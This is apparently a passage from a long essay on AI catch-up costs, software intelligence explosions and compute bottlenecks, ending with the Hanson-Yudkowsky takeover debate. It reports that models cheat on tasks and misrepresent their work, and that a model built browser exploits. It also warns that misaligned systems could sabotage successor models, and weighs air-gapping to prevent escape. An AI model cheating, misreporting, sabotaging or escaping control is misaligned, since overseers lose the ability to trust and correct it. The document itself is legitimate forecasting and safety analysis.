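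A trend line drawn through so few models can be very wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. A commenter on the full version of the MIRI post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, also argued that the method overstates progress, because developers tune newer models to do well on tests and because test questions leak into the training data. The author accepted these limitations but was less persuaded by the objection that newer models have reasoning training, since a better way to train is progress. However, reasoning models also use more compute each time they run, which the estimates don't include.

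Epoch AI's post gives its author's best guess as about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold, when the later stages of training are included. That seems a sensible middle value, because the threefold figure comes mostly from an older period and covers only pretraining, while the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights and a short period in which developers introduced reasoning models.

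### Better data and bigger runs

If efficiency rose tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is almost six years older. The two have fairly similar designs, so new algorithms can hardly explain the whole difference. Epoch AI considers two other explanations, and both matter for anyone who hopes to catch up using only a few chips.

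Training data has improved. GPT-2 learned from raw web pages, while developers now filter their data heavily and have existing models write some of it. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and took only 3 per cent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, but it can't help the first developer to reach a new one.

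The other explanation is that some methods help only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by comparing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the run. Other changes, such as a better procedure for adjusting the network, gave about the same gain at every size.

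Their results imply a total gain of more than 20,000 times when extended to runs of 10^23 FLOP, or about 2.2 times a year on average. Most of the gain comes from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so this result extends their trends by a factor of 100,000. The researchers also took their estimate of the gain from better data from other studies. Their comparison of LSTMs and transformers is good evidence that scale matters, but the exact yearly rate is less certain.

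In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose a new design makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times more efficient at 10^25. A company that scales up its runs to 10^25 after discovering the design will record a fourfold gain, while anyone who stays at 10^20 will gain almost nothing.

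### Open-weight models

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers in the network, anyone whose computer has enough memory can run the model without having to train one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion parameters and takes up a little over 10 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in four bits, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although the two took about the same compute to train.

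Larger open-weight models need a server. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters at four bits each. The biggest closed models may need more. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that GPT-5 was small enough for an eight-chip server, but that Anthropic's Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters and runs on a much larger system of linked TPUs.

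Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, a few months after o1's release and with less training compute. Open-weight models small enough to run on a personal computer are less than a year behind the frontier. These lags are measured from a closed model's release, so they exclude any earlier period when its developer used it privately.

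Some of the resulting abilities are dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on the web browser Firefox. When programmers publish a security fix, they reveal the flaw it repairs, and attackers can exploit that flaw against people who haven't installed the fix. GLM 5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human help. A web page carrying the attack could read files on a visitor's computer. The same experiment failed on Chrome. Attacks like this used to require a lot of time and expertise, or access to a restricted frontier model.

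The model developed these attacks in an offline sandbox, though a criminal would need a live interface to use them.

### Catching up with eight accelerators

A server with eight H100s, running at 40 per cent of full speed, performs 8 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 FLOP in a year, or about 10^23. A small group training its own model from scratch on one such server would need about three years to match the computation used to train GPT-3, and about 5,000 years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

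If better methods divide the requirement by g every year, the group has to wait t years, where g^t = 5,000, so t = ln 5,000 / ln g. The last column of the table shows the wait for a richer group with 800 accelerators, which needs only a 50-fold reduction.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Wait with 8 accelerators | Wait with 800 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 10^23 FLOP | about 10.8 years | about 5 years |
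| 3 | Ho and colleagues, models of 2012 to 2023 | 7.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, estimate of 2025 | 4.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | Best guess in Epoch AI's post | 3.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median line | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 2.1 years | 1 year |

Both groups then need up to a year for the training run. Doubling the speed of the eight accelerators would shorten the wait by only about seven and a half months at a threefold yearly gain and two months at a 60-fold gain.

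The calculation assumes that the gains continue at a constant rate, but nobody has observed a 60-fold gain for more than a couple of years. Much of the past gains may also have come from methods that work best in big runs. These methods would help less and less as the group tried to get the same ability from smaller runs, so the wait for eight accelerators is probably longer than the table shows.

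Memory could also stop the group. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes for every parameter, because they store running averages as well as the parameter itself. Eight H100s can therefore train a model of up to about 40 billion parameters without using slower memory elsewhere in the machine. If the ability in question needs a larger model, waiting for cheaper training won't be enough.

The group also has to know the new methods and obtain the better data. Leading companies keep much of this secret. Distillation would help only if somebody sells access to a strong model or publishes its weights, and a company that feared being copied could refuse to do either.

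The computation needed to learn different abilities may also fall at different rates. Most of the estimates rely on test scores, which a developer can improve by choosing data that resembles the tests. If the computation needed to learn mathematics falls tenfold in one year and the computation needed to learn translation falls tenfold in the next, an average over both will overstate the progress in each.

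Even the starting figure is uncertain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but did not seem much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. If other companies could already match it with a fifth of the compute, the gap for eight accelerators was a factor of 1,000 rather than 5,000. That would shorten the wait by about a year and a half at a threefold yearly gain.

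### Being first and coming later

The first developer to build a model with a given ability has to pay for much more than the final training run, because it has no larger model to imitate and doesn't know which methods will work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that companies experiment first to be sure of their algorithms before committing to an expensive run. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's Alex Paino has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, so some of these experiments have to be big.

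Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This spending covers research and serving customers as well as training. OpenAI says its models' predictions improved unusually fast in 2026 mainly because of long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent because AI did some of the research.

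A second company can repeat the result sooner and more cheaply. Microsoft reported in November 2026 that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Many other organisations have the chips to try. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google's and Meta's AI laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. New capacity has been doubling every nine months.

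This gives the outside world two kinds of warning. Before a new ability appears, people can see a few companies building very large data centres, though they can't tell from the buildings what the models will be able to do. After it appears, small groups can't train something similar for some time. On the estimates above, the delay would be between two and eleven years for a group with eight accelerators, and half as long for one with 800.

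The interval only helps if the public knows that it has begun. When OpenAI announced the 722 mathematics papers, it had not released the model that wrote them, and another developer could use a model like that privately for months without mentioning it. If the first developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, anyone who gets them can skip the interval and run the model as soon as they have the necessary hardware. The cost of training would give a government years to repair its hospitals' software before criminals could attack it, but only while the weights stayed secret and no developer released an open-weight model of similar ability.

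## Automated AI research inside one data centre

The estimate that a small group would need two to eleven years to catch up with today's largest models assumes that training methods keep improving at about the pace human researchers have set. If AI systems did the research, the methods might improve much faster, and the company running those systems might not need any more chips. Chan and colleagues call this a software-driven intelligence explosion. As in the closed-room picture, the improvement happens inside, but in a data centre full of accelerators instead of on a few machines. Outsiders may learn of it only when the company chooses to tell them.

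*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compared the tipping point assumed in Yudkowsky's 2001 argument to the one in a pile of uranium, where a chain reaction grows only if each atom that splits causes, on average, more than one other to split. He argued that an AI could use its gains immediately to improve itself further, without waiting for a new chip factory. His AI could also buy or steal time on other people's servers. The software-driven version leaves out this outside computing power and assumes that the number of chips stays fixed.

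Much AI research can be done in isolation because its results can be checked inside the data centre. An AI system can change a training program, train a small model on the company's own chips, and measure how well that model predicts text it has never seen. If the score improves for the same amount of computing, the change worked, at least at that scale. None of this needs a live connection to the outside world, so in principle a company could disconnect the building from the internet and continue the research. That would be isolated development on many processors, though the resulting skills might not carry over to fields such as medicine.

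The artificial workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that as one researcher's working day. This gives 20 million researchers, though they allow that the number could be ten times higher or lower. Today's models are not expert researchers, and OpenAI also needs its chips to serve customers. But if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's models, even the low estimate of two million would be far more than the few thousand researchers a leading company employs.

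### When progress speeds up

Millions of extra researchers would not necessarily cause an explosion, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. Economists who study research often combine the two effects in one formula:

g = c × E^λ / A^β

- *A* is the level of the software. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work.
- *g* is the growth rate of A, such as 10 per cent a month.
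- *E* is research effort, measured as a number of researchers, human or artificial.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower.
- *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a given number of researchers can achieve only half the growth rate once A has doubled.
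- *c* is a constant that sets the overall speed.

With a fixed number of human researchers, g falls as A rises. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time A doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k depends on the number of chips. Substituting gives g = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β). The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being greater than 1.

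This ratio, the *returns to research effort*, is roughly the number of times A doubles when total research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples A. The chips can then run four times as many researchers, more than enough for the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort raises A by only about 40 per cent, so the workforce grows too little to sustain the pace of progress.

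Chan and colleagues calculate how fast an explosion might go, using average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. They assume that the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next takes 76 per cent as long. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

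Most of the speed-up comes at the end of those 17 months. The nine doublings in the calculation would take about 40 months at today's pace, so the company would finish them roughly two years ahead of its old schedule. The λ of 1.40 is also generous, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

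Training runs may be too slow for this timetable. From the third onwards, each doubling takes less than three months, but a large training run can take three months or more. A company could keep improving one model after its main training run, or use more efficient methods to shorten new runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can help. If they fail, what Ord calls the generation time stops falling, however many AI researchers the company can run.

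### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from historical growth rates. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as one measure of effort. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both from the research organisation Forethought, give two other estimates. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate and collects the others.

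| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

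Four of the six ranges have 1 well inside them, so they are compatible with both an explosion and a fizzle. The data is also poor. Counting papers on language leaves out work in other fields, such as the image-recognition research that inspired the "residual connections" in today's language models, and counting staff at AI companies leaves out ideas from universities. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, would raise r.

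A fixed stock of chips could slow software progress. Past progress happened while computing power was growing very quickly, and some methods help mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. But most estimates of software progress cover only pretraining, so they miss the gains from later stages of training.

The formula itself becomes unreliable if the workforce grows too fast. With infinitely many researchers, it predicts instant, infinite progress. Ho and Whitfill point out that no number of brilliant researchers could achieve that in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

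### More researchers or better ones

The formula also treats more researchers and better researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore has two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work each chip does on those tasks. Suppose a company's AI becomes a thousand times cheaper to run but still can't decide which experiments are worth doing. People have to make those decisions, which soon limits how fast the research can go. Suppose instead that the AI learns to do every task but gets no cheaper. The company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its workforce stops growing. An explosion requires both kinds of progress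 to be fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates capability growth from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Combined with data on how long tasks take people, it suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work left to humans. The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to be above 1.

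In 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published evidence, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges. The more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on the speed of efficiency progress, which is poorly known. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of speeds and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

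Even if r is 1.07, the acceleration would be slow. With that value and the original λ, the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' calculation takes about five and a half years. Software would have to become tens of billions of times better in that time, and it may reach its limits long before it improves that much. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could be the most important constraint.

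### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

A researcher with a promising idea for improving AI usually has to train a model to test it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips for ten test runs a week. If it adds 100,000 artificial researchers but no chips, it will choose its runs much more carefully but will still get only ten results a week.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour and K the computing power for experiments. If both have equal weight, effective research effort is

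E = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 1, this becomes E = √(K × L). If K and L both start at 1 and K stays fixed, increasing L to 1,000 raises effective research from 1 to √1,000, or about 32. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes E = 2/(1/K + 1/L), and the same thousandfold increase in the workforce raises effective research from 1 to only 2/(1 + 0.001), or slightly less than 2.

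| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, no amount of labour can push research past a ceiling, but that ceiling can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that, in a case corresponding to a σ of 0.83, unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times faster, so a year's progress would take less than two weeks. That would be an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, though progress could not keep accelerating.

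Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate when growth would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1. If σ equals 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in the formula, which is 2 when labour and computing have equal weight. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

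Equal weights may overstate the importance of labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing. With σ at 1, that share cuts effective r to a third of its estimated value, which puts all of their estimates below 1. The estimate for language models, for example, falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, companies should buy much more of it per employee if it can easily replace staff, and only slightly more if it can't. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

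In the first analysis, σ is 2.58, which means that computing and labour can easily replace each other. In the second, it is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The results differ because the first analysis measures raw computing, while the second measures experiments at close to the scale of the newest models. Raw computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee. But the newest models were growing quickly, so the cost of each experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that they had no good substitute for large experiments.

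The second analysis addresses the better question, but its data is weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing by company and year, so they set it at one-third of training computing in every case, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data. The analysis also adjusts for training computing, so headcount is almost the only thing left that could vary with prices. The one-third assumption could easily produce an estimate near zero. It is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

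Better evidence would have to come from experiments on research itself. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how many useful innovations they find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

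### Could experiments get cheaper?

Better algorithms can let a fixed number of chips run more experiments. Forethought points out that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If A doubles and each experiment needs half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many automated researchers. Both inputs then grow together, so the bottleneck disappears and an explosion again requires only that r is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

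Better algorithms let a data centre run more experiments if each experiment has a fixed goal, such as training a model as good as last year's. But the number of useful experiments would not rise if each one had to use a certain fraction of the computing in the company's largest training run. A better algorithm would make that run produce a more powerful model, but the company would still use all the computing it had set aside, and a test at a tenth of that scale would still take a tenth as much.

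Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a test a thousandth of the size is good enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. Researchers already predict a large model's error from the errors of a series of smaller ones, and AI systems might find better ways to do this. But some ideas that pass small tests fail at large scale, and a laboratory that relied on such tests could also reject an idea as important as the transformer if its advantage appeared only at large scale.

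The answer may also vary with the type of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs. Progress might then come in spurts. If two steps each use half the computing in a training run, and AI makes one of them need almost none, the whole run needs about half as much computing as before. That amount can't fall much further until somebody improves the other step.

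### What the laboratories report

AI companies now publish some measurements of how much research their models do, but most of these are self-reported and hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. It also reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work, meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that figure rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

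Anthropic estimated how far AI had automated its model research by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task and weighting each by the staff time spent on it. It used its own models to rate how automated each kind was. Tadepalli wanted to use the task list to measure capability but couldn't, because Anthropic had published only the totals.

Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. This is consistent with the 26 per cent figure. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Claude's help with work that people lead could raise the speed-up, but waiting for experiments would lower it.

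OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and decide what to research. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

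Chan and colleagues also report that the models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

AI has already made some improvements to AI training. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 70 such discoveries, and each might be harder to find than the one before.

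### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether today's AI could keep accelerating its own progress. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the result is above 1:

1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year.
2. The second is how much research effort rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests.
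3. The third is how strongly that index responds to more efficient algorithms, which they estimate at about 6.5.

The second number has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

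Nobody has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still uncertain. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well short of 15 per cent. The staff's estimate is probably also too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

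Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening. A two-year average can hide a recent jump, since one extra point probably helps much more when a model can already do most of a researcher's job. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't disclose the share.

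The "not yet" conclusion also depends on the return to research, the same uncertain ratio that underlies the forecasts of an explosion. If that return were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent and the fourfold estimate would pass it. The two studies measure research inputs somewhat differently, so this swap is only approximate, but it shows that the conclusion holds by only a small margin.

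### Who could start an explosion, and who would see it

If useful experiments need many processors, automated research will make the largest companies faster, but they will still depend on hardware. A company that had already tried the ideas it could test with few processors would have to buy more chips or build another data centre, both of which outsiders can see. A government could slow progress by limiting the supply of chips. Such a limit would give everyone a lot of time if σ is 0.5, because research on a fixed stock of chips could never go more than twice as fast. It would give much less time if σ is 0.83, since a company could still make years of progress in weeks before reaching the ceiling.

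If experiments need few processors, most of the outside signs of the explosion disappear. The data centre would use about as much electricity as before, and its owner would have no reason to order extra chips. Competitors might not know that anything had changed. Only people with access to the company's research would see that each new version was arriving sooner than the last, and as AI took over more of the work, fewer of them would understand how the new versions were made. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could use this loss of oversight to sabotage the development of their successors.

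Even if experiments needed little compute, automating AI research in a basement would still be impractical, because the artificial researchers also need chips to run on. A cluster with a hundredth of the chips could run only a hundredth as many researchers. By the formula for g, if λ is 1, its first doubling would take 100 times as long, or more than 37 years instead of 4.5 months. A small group would do much better to wait for a large company's methods to leak.

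Cutting a data centre off from outside networks is a more realistic safeguard for automated AI research than for an AI that has to learn from customers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research to take place on networks with no outside connection. This would make it harder for a system to escape or for a thief to copy it. But it would hardly slow the research, so people outside could end up dealing with a far more capable system than the one they first isolated.

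To tell which of these situations they are in, governments would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures from any company on how much it spends running AI researchers.

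## The argument that ability must be learned in the wider economy

AI systems in a sealed data centre can test new training methods on its chips, so they might become very good at AI research. It is less clear that they would become good at running a hospital or winning an election. Some writers think they would not, because people learn most of what these jobs require by doing them, and because the knowledge is scattered among millions of people and firms. If so, a system would have to work in the wider economy before it could surpass the people and firms there.

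Robin Hanson, the economist who later argued with Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero, made an early version of this case in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from both sides.

### Why Engelbart did not take over the world

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself. Once its costs are low enough, it plans to expand suddenly and dominate most industries. What would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working?

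The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

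Yudkowsky thought the difference was how directly a project's output improves the thing doing the work. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. An AI that rewrote its own way of thinking would do the next rewrite with a better mind.

Hanson later described the disagreement in terms of content and architecture. A system's content is its many small, separable features, and its architecture is the few important features that everything else depends on. In a program that plans deliveries, for example, the fact that lorries can't use a certain bridge is content, while how the program learns from late deliveries is architecture. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, developers who follow common standards can share or sell that content, and no project is likely to get far ahead of the rest.

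Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, not knowledge of them. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person, so a few programmers acting as teachers, and later a large store of electronic data, would be enough. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he added that people make poor use of the experimental results they already have, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other cannot connect their findings as well as one mind that has read all their papers. A commenter objected that the AI could draw up many hypotheses from existing knowledge but would still have to test them, citing the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as an example. Another replied that people greatly overestimate how many observations an effective AI would need.

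Both commenters could be right. A better reader might find evidence in old hospital records that an existing drug helps with a second disease. But if two theories predict the same results for every experiment anyone has done, rereading those experiments won't show which is correct.

### How the 2008 positions have aged

Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky offered a growing baby as a possible counterexample. Hanson replied that genes already guide a baby towards useful patterns, and that its parents direct its attention and tell it a great deal. He thought an AI would also have to inherit much of what humans know.

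They also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs that had each seen an apple would store the idea in incompatible forms, so improvements would tend to stay inside one system. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as car designs did after early makers tried steam.

A later review of their predictions, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, finds Hanson more accurate about sharing. Most developers now use the same basic network design, adapt one another's trained networks, and can sometimes combine two related image models by averaging their weights. The review also credits Hanson with giving more weight to hardware. It finds Yudkowsky more accurate about Cyc, a hand-built collection of common-sense facts that Hanson considered promising and modern language models have far surpassed.

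Language models partly support both sides on content. They depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge, as Hanson expected, and are trained on far more text than any person could read. But they learn it through one general method, which is close to what he called a fantasy. The knowledge of millions of people also ends up in a single file that one company can own. Hanson's argument that no project can gather enough content by itself is therefore weak for anything people have written down, though it is stronger for knowledge they haven't.

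Hanson (2011) argued in *Debating Yudkowsky* that, for a sudden takeover, an AI that began knowing almost nothing would have to learn so well that within weeks it knew more than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky cited humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees as one piece of evidence that better architecture could be this powerful. Hanson attributed that dominance to culture, because language let people pass on and accumulate insights. The example does not settle the matter, since people needed brains capable of language before they could accumulate insights that way.

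### What thinking harder can't provide

Sebastian Benthall tried to identify the limits of self-improvement using statistics. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, started from a formula in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it grows. O is the effort put into improving the system, and R, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. If O rises in proportion to I while R stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate, with no explosion.

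To see what might make R rise, Benthall considered prediction, which is useful for almost any goal. He imagined a system that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
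- It can start with a better *prior*, meaning the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Benthall thinks it has no intelligent way to choose one without evidence.
- It can get better data, which requires it to interact with whatever it wants to predict.

Suppose a café chain thinks that either 50 or 60 per cent of its customers would enjoy a new soup, and that the two are equally likely. Ten customers try the soup and six enjoy it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true figure is 60 per cent rises from 50 to 55 per cent. A computer a million times faster would calculate the same probability. To become more certain, the chain needs more customers to try the soup. If another 990 do, and 600 of the 1,000 enjoy it, the chain can be almost certain that the true figure is 60 per cent.

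Benthall shows that these limits exist but not how close today's systems are to them, and a limit far above human ability would do little to reduce the risk. His point about priors is also less restrictive than it sounds, because a developer can choose a network design using some of its stored data and test the design on the rest. Benthall accepts that his argument is not decisive. His point about data is the strongest, and it led him to recommend that people worried about AI pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

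### Teaching at the speed of speech

Philip Paquette argued in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) that an AI system's learning is limited by how fast one mind can pass knowledge to another. In his view, words mean nothing to a system until someone who knows their meaning teaches it, so it could not gain knowledge just by processing a lot of text. It would first need something like a high-school education, which he thought would take people at least a year to provide, and reading every book would take at least another year. He therefore thought it implausible that a single system could learn enough in days or weeks to take over.

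Later the same year, GPT-3 undermined the first part of this argument by learning to write essays and answer questions from stored text. Paquette believes understanding requires senses, so he could reply that GPT-3 did not understand what it wrote, but that would not make such a system less capable.

His point about speed still applies to knowledge that exists only in people's heads. An expert who talks at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day for 250 days, produces 18 million words in a year, which is a tiny amount of text for a large language model. But a company could interview 10,000 experts at once and train one model on everything they said. Paquette accepts that brains running on computers could, in theory, pass existing knowledge to each other almost instantly. The number of experts willing to talk might then matter more than how fast each one talks.

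### Reed's argument

The fullest recent version of the case is Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he does not expect superintelligence in every field to follow quickly. He warns readers that he makes some of his claims flippantly. The argument has five steps:

1. Most skills take practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies do not have data that would let a model practise.
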